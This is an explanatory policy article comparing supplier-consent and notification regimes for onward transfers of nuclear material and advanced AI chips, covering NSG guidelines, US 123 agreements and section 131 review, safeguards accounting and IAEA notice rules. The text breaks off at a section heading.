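# Supplier consent and simple notice for onward transfers of nuclear goods and AI chips

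## Who may refuse when nuclear material or AI chips are passed on

A retransfer is the passing of nuclear material or equipment from the state that first bought it to a third state. The term also covers material the buyer has made with the purchase, such as plutonium. United States export law uses the term re-export for sending a controlled item, such as the advanced chips that train and run AI systems, from one foreign country to another. Governments that sell these goods often want a say over such onward transfers. Some rules require their prior consent, which lets them approve or refuse a transfer before it happens. Others require only notification, a duty to tell a government or an international body, which has no power to refuse.

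In August 1978, Japan asked the United States for approval to send used reactor fuel to Britain. The United States had sold Japan the fuel, and Britain had a plant for reprocessing, the chemical separation of plutonium and uranium from used fuel. *Nuclear Cooperation with Other Countries* (Kerr and Nikitin 2026) describes the request as the first test of a procedure that Congress had created earlier that year.

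B will normally have to tell the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), because B has accepted safeguards, the accounting and inspections the Agency uses to try to detect the diversion of nuclear material to weapons. B has to ask A only if it promised to when it bought the fuel. C can always decline the cargo. The parties to the *Joint Convention on the Safety of Spent Fuel Management* recognise in its preamble that any state may ban imports of foreign spent fuel. The IAEA ordinarily cannot refuse, although under an older kind of safeguards agreement it can hold the fuel in B until it is satisfied with the safeguards in C.

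If B ships to C without A's approval, A has limited remedies. Suppose A is the United States and B has no nuclear weapons. The U.S. Code's *International Activities* subchapter requires American negotiators to secure a right to take supplied material back, but only if B explodes a nuclear device or ends an agreement for IAEA safeguards. An unapproved shipment to C is neither, so A cannot demand the fuel back unless its agreement with B goes further. A can still stop future exports. Kerr and Nikitin note that the United States must do so once the President determines that a state has materially violated its cooperation agreement, though the President may waive the cut-off. If B reported the shipment and C keeps the fuel under safeguards, B has quite possibly broken a promise to A without breaking any to the IAEA.

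### Why the seller's interest outlasts the sale

Fresh fuel for most power reactors is low-enriched uranium, which cannot be used in a bomb without further enrichment. In the reactor, some of that uranium turns into plutonium, which can be used in a bomb once it is separated from the rest of the fuel. B therefore ends up with a more dangerous material than the one A sold. American law addresses this by extending the supplier's conditions to whatever the buyer produces with the supplied material. Specialists use the term "obligated material" for nuclear material that carries a supplier's conditions wherever it goes. The required guarantee of safeguards lasts as long as the material stays under B's control, even if the agreement itself has ended, because plutonium-239, the isotope that matters most for weapons, has a half-life of 24,000 years.

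Officials worry about even small quantities of nuclear material. *Subsequent arrangements*, a section of the U.S. Code, requires the Secretary of Energy to send two congressional committees a report with reasons before the United States may approve the onward transfer of more than 500 grams of plutonium from reprocessed American-supplied fuel. If the plutonium is to go to a state without nuclear weapons, the most important factor is "timely warning", meaning whether the United States would learn of a diversion well before that state could turn the material into an explosive device. On this reasoning, the power to refuse a shipment serves partly to give the United States more time to respond.

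A chip changes much less in use than nuclear fuel does. After a year in B's data centre it is the same chip, somewhat behind the newest ones. B can resell it, ship it to C, or rent it to a customer in C who uses it over a network while the hardware stays in B. Renting moves no goods across a border, so a rule about shipments does not obviously apply. This has no good nuclear parallel, because nobody can use B's plutonium from abroad. Nuclear consent rights also extend to plutonium made with supplied fuel. A chip rule with the same reach would have to follow the AI models that B trained on the chips, and anyone who holds a model can copy it.

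### The agencies and governments involved

In a state with a comprehensive, or "full-scope", agreement, IAEA safeguards cover all peaceful nuclear material, and the Agency maintains a single inventory of it "irrespective of its origin". That phrase comes from the model agreement, which the NPT Briefing Book's *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026) reprints. In the A-B-C case, the inventory is designed to show how much plutonium B holds, so A and B have to work out between themselves which part of it carries A's conditions.

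The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) is a group of 48 supplier governments that follow common guidelines for nuclear exports. Seven of them began meeting in London in 1975, after India's 1974 nuclear test showed that a state could use peaceful nuclear technology to make an explosive. The group has no formal secretariat or general budget, and it decides by consensus. Its guidelines are not legally binding. Each government applies them through its own export licensing, chiefly to items on a shared "trigger list", so called because exporting them triggers a requirement for safeguards. *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026), the group's account of itself published by the IAEA, states that the group takes no collective decisions on licence applications. The NSG therefore cannot refuse B's shipment and can only settle what A should demand of B at the time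 of sale.

The United States requires more than the group's minimum. It sells reactors and fuel only under a 123 agreement, named after the section of the Atomic Energy Act that prescribes its contents. The agreement must include B's promise not to pass material on without American consent. If B later asks for that consent, the United States grants any approval through a subsequent arrangement. The Secretary of Energy makes the decision, but needs the Secretary of State's concurrence and must consult the Secretary of Defense and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC).

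A different office, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), licenses the export and re-export of AI chips. The Commerce Department also controls exports of nuclear-related dual-use goods, which have ordinary industrial uses as well, and Kerr and Nikitin point out that these exports need no 123 agreement. In this respect AI chips are more like dual-use goods than nuclear fuel. American control over re-exported chips rests on American law, which BIS applies to companies abroad as well as at home, whereas control over used fuel rests on a promise from one government to another. Chips also have no equivalent of the IAEA, as no international agency inspects data centres or keeps an inventory of what is in them.

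### From a report afterwards to a flat prohibition

Rules for onward transfers differ in how much of the decision they leave to B. The table lists them from weakest to strongest, as they would apply to a shipment from B to C. C may refuse the shipment under all of them.

| Rule | Who can stop the shipment | What silence means |
|---|---|---|
| Report afterwards | Nobody | Nothing, since the fuel has already gone |
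| Notice before | Nobody, though the recipient of the notice can inspect or protest | B ships as planned |
| Notice with an objection window | The holder of the objection, until the window closes | Approval |
| Passed-on assurances | C, by declining to give the promises | A's silence changes nothing; C's silence blocks the shipment |
| Advance consent | A, when it negotiates the terms | Approval, for anything inside the agreed class |
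| Case-by-case consent | A, every time | Refusal, for as long as it lasts |
| Flat prohibition | Nobody needs to, since the ban already covers the shipment | The ban stands |

The basic accounting duty in safeguards is to report changes after they happen. Under the model agreement, a state must report changes in its inventory within 30 days of the end of the month in which they occurred, so it may report a 1 March shipment as late as 30 April. The report is still useful then, because C also reports what it receives. If a cask arrives in C with less plutonium than it held when it left B, their figures will differ.

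The Agency asks for earlier notice of larger shipments. In the United States, for instance, the NRC's *Circumstances requiring advance notification* requires exporters to give written notice of any proposed shipment of more than one effective kilogram (a unit that weights uranium by its enrichment) to a state without nuclear weapons. The model agreement provides for inspectors to identify the material before it leaves and, if possible, to verify its quantity and composition. The Agency learns more this way than it would from a report in April, but the shipment does not depend on what the inspectors find.

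A waiting period only delays a transfer, while an objection window also lets a legislature vote to stop it. After the report to Congress on a retransfer for reprocessing, the Secretary of Energy must wait 15 days of session before going ahead, but the statute provides for no vote in that time. By contrast, when the United States and India signed an arrangement in 2010 on reprocessing in two new Indian plants, Congress could have stopped it with a joint resolution within 30 days of session. Congress passed none, so the arrangement could go ahead. For the 123 agreements themselves, inaction by Congress can have opposite results. An ordinary agreement may enter into force after 60 days of session unless Congress enacts a disapproval, while one that the President has exempted from any of the statutory conditions lapses unless Congress enacts an approval in the same period. A disapproval also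 has to become law, so it needs either the signature of the President who wanted the agreement or enough votes to override a veto. These windows belong to A's own legislature, but an international body could hold one in the same way.

With passed-on assurances, B may transfer the goods to C without A's consent if C makes the same promises that B made. The Zangger Committee, an informal group of 39 exporting states that interprets the export clause of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), uses this approach. Its members' goods may go on to a non-nuclear-weapon state outside the treaty only if that state accepts safeguards on them, according to the committee's working paper in the NPT Briefing Book's *Export Controls* (2026). The NSG expects the same assurances for its trigger-list items generally, and also expects prior consent for the most sensitive of them, including enrichment and reprocessing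 equipment and material usable in weapons. The weakness of assurances alone is that A has to trust B's judgement of whether C will keep its promises.

Advance consent is approval that the supplier gives once, for a period of years, for a named class of transfers, destinations or facilities. Japan is the standard example. For a decade after 1978, the United States handled Japan's requests through successive arrangements. In 1988, a revised agreement gave consent for 30 years to shipments of used fuel to Europe for reprocessing. Under such a scheme the supplier can still refuse, but it has used most of that power in negotiating the agreement, so the recipient can plan its reactors around the agreed terms.

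A supplier that decides on consent case by case can block a transfer without formally refusing it, by delaying its reply. Before the British government licenses the re-export of trigger-list items, it must obtain "retransfer consents" from the country of origin. Its *Export of nuclear equipment, material and technology* warns exporters that the NSG guidelines set no deadline for governments to reply. Licensing offices can soften or harden a case-by-case rule by announcing a presumption of approval or of denial, which is the default answer to an application unless there is reason to decide otherwise.

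Under the strictest rules, transfers are banned in advance, so nobody decides case by case. United Nations Security Council resolutions prohibit any seller from supplying North Korea with anything on the NSG's lists, whatever North Korea promises. Bans in national law tend to allow exceptions. The United States, for example, forbids nuclear exports to any state it has designated as a sponsor of terrorism, but the President can waive the ban.

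The table is not ordered by effectiveness. Case-by-case consent from a supplier that approves every request may stop fewer transfers than advance consent limited to two named reprocessing plants.

### Where the positions part

Disputes over these rules are mostly about whether a refusal can be enforced, whether other suppliers will undercut it, and who should have the power to refuse.

A's right of consent is hard to enforce in the A-B-C case. Once the casks are in C, A's main sanction is to stop selling to B, which hurts B only as long as B needs A's fuel. If B depends heavily on that fuel, the right is worth a lot even if A cannot get the material back. Otherwise, it may amount to little more than a right to be notified, though B would risk offending A by ignoring a refusal. Enforcement is harder still for chips, because a buyer that quietly resells them, or rents them to someone it should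 not, may leave no trace that an exporting government would see.

Nuclear suppliers have worried about undercutting from the start. The exporters who founded the Zangger Committee in the early 1970s wanted common conditions "on a basis of fair commercial competition", since a seller who insists on safeguards loses orders to one who does not. For dual-use goods, the NSG has a partial remedy. A member that refuses a transfer notifies the others, and they undertake not to approve such a transfer without consulting it first. But they only have to consult, and the group has no mechanism for limiting supply. The remedy also applies only to members. Similarly, how effective a refusal by BIS is depends on what other chip makers can offer the buyer.

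The supplier is the obvious candidate to hold the power of refusal, because it made the goods and can withhold the next ones. Buyers have long objected that suppliers write the conditions among themselves. The NSG acknowledges in the IAEA circular that outsiders fear it wants to deprive them of nuclear technology or impose requirements they had no part in drafting. Giving the power to an international body would partly answer that objection, but the body would also decide on narrower grounds than a supplier does. Under the older safeguards system in the NPT Briefing Book, the IAEA must hold back a transfer of safeguarded material until one of a short list of conditions applies, mostly that the material will be under acceptable safeguards in C or that it is going back to the state that supplied it. The list does not let the IAEA refuse because it distrusts C or wants something from B, as a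 supplier government can.

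## The case for supplier consent, and how it works in nuclear trade

Supplier governments that insist on prior consent want to judge for themselves where their goods end up. A treaty can list the conditions that a buyer must meet, but it can hardly list every reason to distrust one. Article III.2 of the NPT, as reprinted by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026), forbids parties to supply nuclear material or specially designed equipment to a state without nuclear weapons unless the material will be under safeguards. This duty falls on whichever state is exporting at the time. If state A sells fuel to state B, the treaty gives A no say in whether B later passes it to state C. The Zangger Committee adds only that a buyer inside the treaty should use the committee's trigger list as a basis for deciding on re-exports. A right of consent lets A share in judging whether to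 trust C, which would otherwise be left to B alone.

### What suppliers want from the right

Suppose A sells nuclear fuel to B in 2026, and B wants to ship the used fuel to C in 2041. By then C may have changed its government, or A may have learned of a smuggling network there. If B needed only C's promises, A's knowledge would not affect the decision. A right of consent lets A apply its conditions and act on its doubts when B proposes the transfer. The NSG accepted similar reasoning for first sales in 1994, when it agreed that a supplier should authorise a transfer only if satisfied that it would not contribute to proliferation, even where the buyer meets every other condition. In its account of itself, published by the IAEA, the group says the rule is meant for "rare but important cases" in which treaty membership may not guarantee a state's good faith.

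Supporters also want A to decide early. Used fuel is so radioactive that a state needs a heavily shielded plant with remote handling to take it apart, but workers can handle separated plutonium oxide in a glove box. For planning, the IAEA estimates that turning the plutonium in used fuel into weapon components takes one to three months, or one to three weeks if it is already separated. A right of consent over reprocessing, and over shipments to a reprocessing plant, lets A decide before B has separated the plutonium. This can limit lawful accumulation, in which B separates tonnes of plutonium under safeguards for reactor fuel it may never make, and is then only weeks from a weapon if its policy changes. It does not slow a state that reprocesses in secret, because such a state will not ask for consent.

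Supplier consent can also bind states that treaties bind weakly. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the NPT, and a member can leave on three months' notice. A supply agreement is a separate promise that a state must make to get a foreign reactor, whatever it thinks of the treaty. The supplier's leverage is greatest before the sale, but it returns whenever B needs fresh fuel, spare parts or a renewed agreement. Most American nuclear cooperation agreements run for 30 years. Kerr and Nikitin list the agreements with Kazakhstan and Ukraine as expiring in 2029 without any terms for renewal, so to continue cooperating under an agreement, the governments will have to negotiate new ones and submit them to Congress for review. A state with its own uranium and reactor industry would feel much less of this pressure.

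Suppliers could abuse such a broad power, but they say they seldom refuse anyone. According to the NSG's account in the IAEA circular, cooperation is the principle and restriction the exception, suppliers have refused few NPT parties, and almost all refusals concerned states with nuclear programmes outside safeguards. That is consistent with the claim that refusals are aimed at the states least covered by the treaties. But the account is the suppliers' own summary, gives no figures, and covers export licences rather than requests to retransfer. Some buyers may also never apply because they expect a refusal, and a count of refusals would leave them out.

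### Paragraphs 8 and 9 of the guidelines

The NSG's Part 1 guidelines, which cover the trigger list, put these arguments into practice as conditions of sale. This section describes the clauses in the thirteenth revision, the IAEA's *Communication received from the Permanent Mission of the Republic of Korea* (2016). The fourteenth revision, the IAEA's *Сообщение, полученное от Постоянного представительства Казахстана* (2019), changed technical entries on graphite and on equipment for cutting up and dissolving used fuel, but its covering letter lists no change to paragraphs 8 or 9. The IAEA published a fifteenth revision on 21 April 2026. A presentation by the Nuclear Suppliers Group (2026) describes it as the end of a three-year round of updates to the control lists, and still gives retransfer controls as paragraph 9.

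Most of the guidelines' basic conditions apply to sales to states without nuclear weapons, but the retransfer controls apply to sales to any state. A should therefore ask Britain or China for the same promises about onward transfers that it asks of any other buyer. Otherwise, others could get around the rules by obtaining the goods through a nuclear-weapon state.

**Paragraph 8** deals with material usable in nuclear weapons. When A sells nuclear material, or a facility that produces weapon-usable material, the agreement should call for A and B to agree on how B may reprocess, store, alter, use or transfer that material. This paragraph is the broader of the two because it covers activities inside B as well as shipments abroad. It is also weaker, because suppliers should include such a provision only "whenever appropriate and practicable", and the standard is "mutual agreement", which A and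 B can reach once, at the time of sale, or separately for every batch. If they write the clause so that nothing may happen until both agree, A effectively has a veto.

Under **paragraph 9(a)**, B must get the same assurances it gave A from anyone to whom it retransfers a trigger-list item. If B resells a reactor vessel to C, C must promise not to use it for a nuclear explosive, must protect it against theft and, if C has no nuclear weapons, must have full-scope safeguards. C must also promise to get the same assurances from D before reselling the vessel. The paragraph also covers trigger-list items that B makes in a plant A supplied, or with the help of A's equipment or technology. Otherwise, B could buy one plant and export its products without any conditions.

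Nothing in 9(a) requires B to ask A anything. **Paragraph 9(b)** adds the supplier's consent in three situations.

The clause that people most easily misread requires a recipient, B, to get the original supplier A's consent for a retransfer to C if B does not require full-scope safeguards as a condition of its own exports. Because the clause depends on what B requires of its customers, B may have accepted inspectors at every site it owns and still need A's consent if it is willing to sell to a C that has not. A's consent then substitutes for confidence in B's export licensing. If B does require full-scope safeguards, A can expect B to refuse the same customers that A would, at least on that ground, and the guidelines require only C's promises.

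A's consent should be required for any retransfer of equipment that could make weapon material, whatever B's licensing record. This covers plants, equipment and technology for enrichment, reprocessing or heavy water production. Heavy water production is included because a reactor that uses heavy water can run on natural uranium, which lets a state produce plutonium without enriching uranium. The consent requirement also covers plants of the same type derived from the originals, since a state that has run one enrichment plant may learn to build another. To limit such copying, the guidelines also call for suppliers of enrichment plants to seek terms at the first sale that do not allow the buyer to replicate the plants.

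The last clause of 9(b) requires consent for retransfers of heavy water itself and of material usable for weapons. Separated plutonium and highly enriched uranium qualify as weapons-usable. Fresh fuel for most power reactors does not, so B may pass it on with assurances alone if B requires full-scope safeguards. Used fuel is harder to classify, because its plutonium is usable only after someone has separated it. A supplier that wants to avoid disputes over used fuel has to put a broader consent requirement in its agreement than the one in paragraph 9.

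Paragraph 9(c) requires these promises to come from governments. A company in B can promise not to resell, but it cannot commit B's licensing office, and it may be bankrupt by the time a resale is proposed. Under paragraph 9(d), suppliers should consider restraint if B's controls on exports and on goods in transit are too weak to make its promises believable. Even if B sincerely intends to ask for A's consent, its customs service may be unable to detect a shipment made without it.

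Paragraph 6 sets further conditions for enrichment and reprocessing plants. A supplier should not sell one unless the buyer belongs to the NPT, complies with its safeguards agreement and has signed an agreement with the supplier that includes assurances on retransfer. Paragraph 4 also gives the supplier a modest right of return. If the IAEA can no longer apply safeguards in B, and B rejects substitute checks worked out with A, B should let A take back the supplied items and those derived from them.

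### Dual-use goods

The NSG wrote separate guidelines for dual-use goods in 1992 because it had evidence that a party to the NPT had bought such goods for a clandestine weapons programme and used them to make trigger-list items. The retransfer rule is paragraph 7 of these guidelines, known as Part 2, in the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of Kazakhstan* (2019). It is still paragraph 7 in the group's 2026 presentation.

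Before a supplier sells a listed machine tool to a country that does not adhere to the guidelines, it should obtain an assurance that the buyer's side will seek its consent before retransferring the machine, or any replica of it, to a third country. Under paragraph 7, the supplier needs no such assurance if the country does adhere. It should still obtain a statement of where and how the buyer will use the machine, and consider the risk that weak export controls in the buyer's country will allow a retransfer.

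As in paragraph 9(b)(1), a state that applies the common rules gains some freedom from its supplier, but here there is less evidence that the state applies them. A state outside the NSG can declare its adherence by writing to the head of the IAEA, and according to the IAEA circular, neither the group nor its members actively verify such declarations. Read literally, paragraph 7 lets a state avoid the consent requirement by sending a letter. A supplier that doubts the letter can still insist on consent, because the guidelines allow it to add conditions.

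### What American law adds

Part 1 also lets every supplier add conditions as a matter of national policy. The United States has used this freedom more than most. The law firm Pillsbury compared export regimes and found that the American one stands out for legally requiring a bilateral agreement for transfers of nuclear material, one that makes retransfers, enrichment and reprocessing subject to American consent.

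Section 123a of the Atomic Energy Act, as summarised by Kerr and Nikitin, lists nine conditions for an agreement with a state that has no nuclear weapons. B must promise not to retransfer without American consent. It must also obtain approval before it enriches or reprocesses supplied material, or material produced with it, and before it stores supplied plutonium or highly enriched uranium. It must keep the material physically secure and use nothing it receives for any military purpose, a broader restriction than the NSG's ban on explosives. If the United States transfers sensitive nuclear technology, the same conditions apply to whatever B builds with it. If B explodes a nuclear device or ends IAEA safeguards, the United States has the right to demand the return of the goods it supplied and any plutonium made with them.

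These conditions can cover material that never came from the United States. If B burns Russian fuel in an American reactor, the United States has a say over the plutonium produced. If B uses American technology in a reprocessing plant, it needs American consent to process any fuel there. Some experts consider these conditions too weak and want buyers to renounce enrichment and reprocessing, as the United Arab Emirates did in 2009, but the Act does not require this.

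Section 123 governs what negotiators must put in the agreement, and section 127 applies much of the same list to each export licence that the NRC issues under it, perhaps twenty years later. For every licence, the NRC must find that safeguards will apply, that physical security is adequate, that B will not use the export for explosives, and that B will neither retransfer nor reprocess without prior American approval. Section 128 adds full-scope safeguards for states without nuclear weapons. If the NRC concludes that an export fails these tests, the President can still authorise it by finding that a refusal would seriously prejudice American non-proliferation aims, but must then put the case before Congress for 60 days of session.

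The United States can export some reactor components without a 123 agreement, but the recipient must still promise not to retransfer them without American consent. The NRC's regulation on retransfers, 10 CFR 110.6, requires holders of American material and equipment to get authorisation from the Department of Energy before retransferring them, unless a licence or exemption already permits an export from the United States to the new destination.

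The table compares the guidelines with American law for goods that B might want to pass to C.

| Goods | NSG guidelines | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh low-enriched fuel, where B requires full-scope safeguards of its customers | C's promises | Consent |
| The same fuel, where B does not | Consent | Consent |
| Used fuel | Consent if its plutonium counts as weapon-usable, otherwise as for fresh fuel | Consent, with a report to Congress if C will reprocess it |
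| Separated plutonium | Consent | Consent, with a report to Congress above 500 grams |
| Dual-use machine tool | Consent if B does not adhere to the guidelines | No 123 agreement needed; the Commerce Department controls exports |

The first row shows the difference an ordinary utility would notice. If B has bought too much fuel and wants to sell some to a well-behaved neighbour, a supplier that follows only the guidelines can let B decide. A buyer of American fuel has to wait for Washington to decide, which is a reason to buy elsewhere. Pillsbury, however, attributes the "unique and substantial hurdles" facing American exporters to the rules on assistance and technology in 10 CFR Part 810, which it calls vaguely worded. It lists the consent rights as another distinguishing feature.

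### A request under section 131

In one example of the A-B-C case, the United States is A, and B holds 20 tonnes of used fuel that the United States supplied. The most common type of used fuel is roughly 1 per cent plutonium, so B's fuel contains about 200 kilograms of plutonium.

If C will only store the fuel, B's request goes to the Department of Energy. If that department, the State Department, the Defense Department or the NRC believes that the transfer "might significantly contribute to proliferation", the Secretary of State must write a formal assessment within 60 days of receiving the proposal. The Department of Energy may not approve the transfer until it has that assessment. The President can waive the 60-day limit if the Secretary of State asks, but must notify the two foreign affairs committees and justify the waiver.

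The Secretary of Energy then has to determine that the transfer "will not be inimical to the common defense and security". This is a lower standard than the one for the original 123 agreement, which required the President to find that cooperation would promote the common defence and security and pose no unreasonable risk to it. The lower standard makes sense if we assume that the agreement has already settled whether B is a suitable partner, but B's suitability is little evidence of C's.

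The Department of Energy publishes its determination and a notice of the proposed arrangement in the Federal Register, the government's official gazette. The approval cannot take effect until 15 days after publication. Publication does not give readers the power to block the transfer, but they can try to change the Secretary's mind.

If C will reprocess the fuel, the transfer also requires a report to Congress and a wait of 15 days of session. Weekends count towards the 15 days, but days when either chamber is formally adjourned for more than three days do not. If the report arrives five days before a four-week recess, the wait lasts 43 calendar days. If Congress ends its final session during the wait, the count begins again when it returns. The President can shorten the wait to 15 calendar days by declaring that an unforeseen emergency requires it.

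The standard for judging proliferation risk depends on the age of C's plant. If the plant had not processed used reactor fuel before 10 March 1978, when the Nuclear Nonproliferation Act became law, the Secretaries of State and Energy must judge that the transfer will not significantly increase the risk of proliferation, with timely warning as the foremost consideration. For an older plant, the Secretary of Energy need only "attempt to ensure" conditions that would give such warning. Congress in effect allowed established plants an easier standard, though the plutonium they produce is just as usable.

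C's plant now holds about 200 kilograms of separated plutonium. If B wants it sent to a fuel factory in D, the United States has to approve again. Because the shipment exceeds 500 grams, Energy must also send Congress another report and wait another 15 days of session. This threshold exempts laboratory samples but covers practically any shipment meant for a power station. About 50 kilograms of used fuel, perhaps a ninth of a single fuel assembly from a common type of reactor, contains 500 grams of plutonium.

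When more than 2 kilograms of plutonium is involved, the Secretary of Energy must also consult the Secretary of Defense on whether the guards and packaging would deter theft and sabotage. If Defense sees a genuine terrorist threat, it must describe the risk in writing, along with the protective measures it considers necessary. Supporters would expect consent to justify its burden at these later reviews, because the material is now in a form that a weapons programme could use within weeks.

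At any of these stages, the United States can refuse B's request or leave it unanswered. The statute requires a notice in the Federal Register before an approval, but a request can fail without one. The published notices therefore show the transfers that went ahead and few of those that officials discouraged. This makes it difficult to test whether consent deters bad transfers or mostly delays harmless ones.

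### Following obligated material through a mixture

So far the example has treated B's fuel as a separate parcel, but plants that convert, enrich or reprocess uranium mix material from many customers. Nobody can tell afterwards which atoms came from the United States. The IAEA's inventory does not sort material by supplier, so governments keep a second set of accounts that does. In these accounts, each batch has a label, often called a flag, for every supplier whose conditions apply to it. Operators carry the labels forward in their records as the material moves.

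Two conventions make this possible. Under proportionality, the output of a process carries a supplier's label in the same proportion as the input. Suppose C's plant dissolves B's 20 tonnes together with 30 tonnes that carry no American conditions, and recovers 500 kilograms of plutonium. American-labelled fuel was 40 per cent of the input, so 200 kilograms of the plutonium carries the American label. (This assumes that both lots were equally rich in plutonium. If they were not, the accountants would work from the plutonium content of each.)

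Under equivalence, any 200 kilograms of the same quality can carry the label. C can send B plutonium from another customer's fuel, and the American conditions will apply to it as if it had come from B's own. Operators may also exchange labels on equal quantities of like material in two countries to avoid shipping it. Suppliers generally forbid exchanges that would move their label to less sensitive material, because an operator could otherwise shift the conditions from a tonne of enriched uranium to a tonne of waste.

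One batch can carry several labels. If uranium was mined in Australia, enriched in the United States and then burned by B in a Canadian-supplied reactor, B may need consent from all three governments for a single shipment, and any one of them can block it.

The accounts give A power over only a quantity of material. If B has 1,000 kilograms of plutonium and 200 carry A's label, A can hold up only those 200. B may send the other 800 to C without asking A, as long as its other suppliers agree. A supporter of consent can fairly answer that A never wanted control of particular atoms, and that what matters is the total amount of plutonium subject to somebody's approval. That answer holds where all suppliers set similar conditions, but if one is more lenient, B will probably use that supplier's material for the transfers A would refuse.

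The accounts also depend heavily on B's bookkeeping. IAEA inspectors can check whether B really has 1,000 kilograms, but the division into 200 and 800 leaves no physical trace they can measure. A relies on B's reports and on records from other states that handled the same batches. The detailed arrangements for these reports are usually in administrative documents under the main agreement, and governments often do not publish these documents.

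### Which of these rules bind

The NSG guidelines are a statement of policy, under which suppliers "should" obtain consent. A supplier that sells plutonium without keeping a right to approve retransfers breaks no treaty by ignoring paragraph 9, although it may well break its own export law. If suppliers believe that a buyer has violated an understanding based on the guidelines, they should consult one another and meanwhile avoid undercutting any measures others take. Under the IAEA text, each supplier should also consider suspending its transfers during the consultations, but each government decides for itself.

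The guidelines become binding when governments write them into agreements or national law. An agreement between A and B commits B under international law, and according to the IAEA circular, many supply arrangements have incorporated NSG conditions. National law binds the officials who issue licences. An American negotiator cannot drop the retransfer guarantee from a 123 agreement as a concession to B, because only the President can exempt an agreement from one of the nine conditions. According to Kerr and Nikitin, no 123 agreement in force has such an exemption, though a separate statute released cooperation with India from some of the Act's requirements.

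Two other duties bind far more states but give A no right of consent. Article III.2 of the NPT requires every party to insist on safeguards when it exports, including B when it ships to C. Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, requires all states to control their exports of weapons-related material. B could meet both duties by reviewing C carefully and licensing the shipment itself, without telling A.

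The agreement between A and B does not bind C. If C has its own agreement with A, that agreement can apply A's conditions to the fuel once it arrives. If C has made promises only to B, A has to rely on B to enforce them.

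## The case for notice without a power to refuse

Requiring consent leaves the decision on a shipment from country B to country C partly with the country that made the goods. Supporters of notice would let B and C decide. They would have B tell an international body what it is sending, let that body check the shipment, and rely on inspections in C afterwards.

In nuclear diplomacy, the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of mostly developing states, comes closest to this view. Indonesia spoke for the movement in two committees of the NPT's review conference on 4 May 2026. The movement demands that a state with full-scope IAEA safeguards face no further restrictions on nuclear trade. Indonesia did not mention retransfers or ask for a notice system as such in either speech. But if suppliers accepted the movement's demand, A would lose its right of consent over shipments to such states, and B would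 owe only the notice that its own safeguards agreement already requires.

### Equal treatment and Article IV

Article IV of the NPT recognises an "inalienable right" of all parties to develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes "without discrimination". Non-aligned states read it as a promise of access to the technology in return for giving up nuclear weapons and letting inspectors in. The Non-Aligned Movement's *Statement by the Delegation of the Republic of Indonesia* (2026), delivered to Main Committee II, calls restrictions on transfers to states with full-scope safeguards "inconsistent with the letter and spirit of the Treaty". On this view, if C has accepted safeguards on all its nuclear material, A has no right to impose a further test.

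The movement also objects to who sets the test. In its statement of the same title (2026) to Main Committee III, the Non-Aligned Movement complains of "undue restrictions" on exports to developing countries through "non inclusive and targeted" control regimes. The Zangger Committee fits that description fairly well. According to its papers, reprinted by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, only actual or potential suppliers may join, and existing members decide by consensus whom to invite. The members also have their own notice system, which buyers cannot see. They send one another confidential annual returns on their exports to non-nuclear-weapon states outside the treaty.

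In both statements, the movement still wants the treaty's members to withhold nuclear goods from states that have neither joined the treaty nor accepted full safeguards. It objects that suppliers use their discretion to favour states outside the treaty over its members. A critic could cite the 2010 American reprocessing arrangement with India, which is outside the NPT but received advance terms that many members do not have.

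Article IV works better as a complaint about fairness than as a legal argument. The treaty gives its members a right to take part in the "fullest possible exchange" of nuclear goods, but that hardly obliges any supplier to sell without conditions. B also agreed to A's consent clause when it bought the fuel. The movement could answer that B had little choice, because the main suppliers had already agreed among themselves what to demand. This is a reasonable point about bargaining power, and it applies most strongly to the sensitive items for which every NSG member is supposed to ask for consent.

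Notice avoids much of this because it applies the same rule to every destination. B owes the IAEA the same notice whether C is A's ally or its rival, and the Agency has no preference about who wins the contract. The equality is incomplete, however, because the five nuclear-weapon states do not have to accept full-scope safeguards. In December 1967, the United States and Britain tried to reduce the difference by offering to accept IAEA safeguards on their own nuclear activities, except those with direct national security significance. The offers helped persuade West Germany and Japan to accept the treaty. This supports the claim that states join more readily when their competitors accept the same burden, though we cannot infer from it how many would have stayed out if the treaty had included a veto over transfers.

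### What a state must tell the IAEA

The main example of notice without a power to refuse is in paragraphs 91 to 97 of the IAEA's model safeguards agreement, known by its document number, INFCIRC/153. A state must notify the Agency before it sends more than one effective kilogram of safeguarded material abroad. For plutonium, this is simply one kilogram. For uranium enriched to 1 per cent or more, the formula is

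effective kilograms = weight in kilograms × enrichment².

Fresh reactor fuel enriched to 4 per cent therefore reaches the threshold at 625 kilograms (1 ÷ 0.04²), while uranium enriched to 90 per cent reaches it at about 1.2 kilograms. For natural uranium, which has a fixed multiplier, the threshold is 10 tonnes. The rule requires early warning of small amounts only when the material is nearly usable in a weapon.

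B cannot avoid the duty to give advance notice by splitting a large order into small shipments, because shipments to the same state within three months count together. B could still send 900 grams of plutonium to C in January and another 900 grams in May without advance notice, but both shipments would appear in its monthly reports.

The notice is due after B and C have concluded their contract, and normally at least two weeks before anyone prepares the material for shipping. B must identify the material and, if possible, give its expected quantity and composition. It must also name the destination and say when and where it will pack the material, roughly when the shipment will leave and arrive, and at what point C will take responsibility. B does not have to say why C wants the material or whether A has agreed, so B can complete the notice truthfully while breaking its promise to A.

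Inspectors may check the material before it leaves and seal it once B has packed it. But paragraph 93 provides that the transfer "shall not be delayed in any way" by anything the Agency does or contemplates in response to the notice. Paragraph 96 has a similar rule for unpacking in C. B therefore does not legally need a reply to its notice, and it may ship on schedule even if the inspectors have not finished or do not like what they find. B breaches the safeguards agreement only if it fails to give the notice or gives a false one.

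This holds even if the material will not be under IAEA safeguards in C. In that case, B must arrange for C to confirm the transfer to the Agency within three months of taking responsibility for the material. If C has no nuclear weapons, B would violate Article III.2 of the NPT by sending the material there, but the notice clause gives the Agency no way to enforce that ban before shipment.

Other clauses help to explain why states were willing to accept the duty. Under the IAEA's text, safeguards must avoid hampering the international exchange of nuclear material, and the Agency may ask only for the minimum information it needs. It must also keep that information confidential from other governments. It may give specific information to its Board of Governors, the group of member states that oversees it, but only as far as its safeguards work requires. A supporter would say that states report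 more willingly when competitors and rivals cannot see their reports. The IAEA will therefore not ordinarily tell A that B is about to ship fuel A supplied. Notice to the IAEA does not replace notice to the supplier, let alone the supplier's consent.

### The fuel shipment under notice alone

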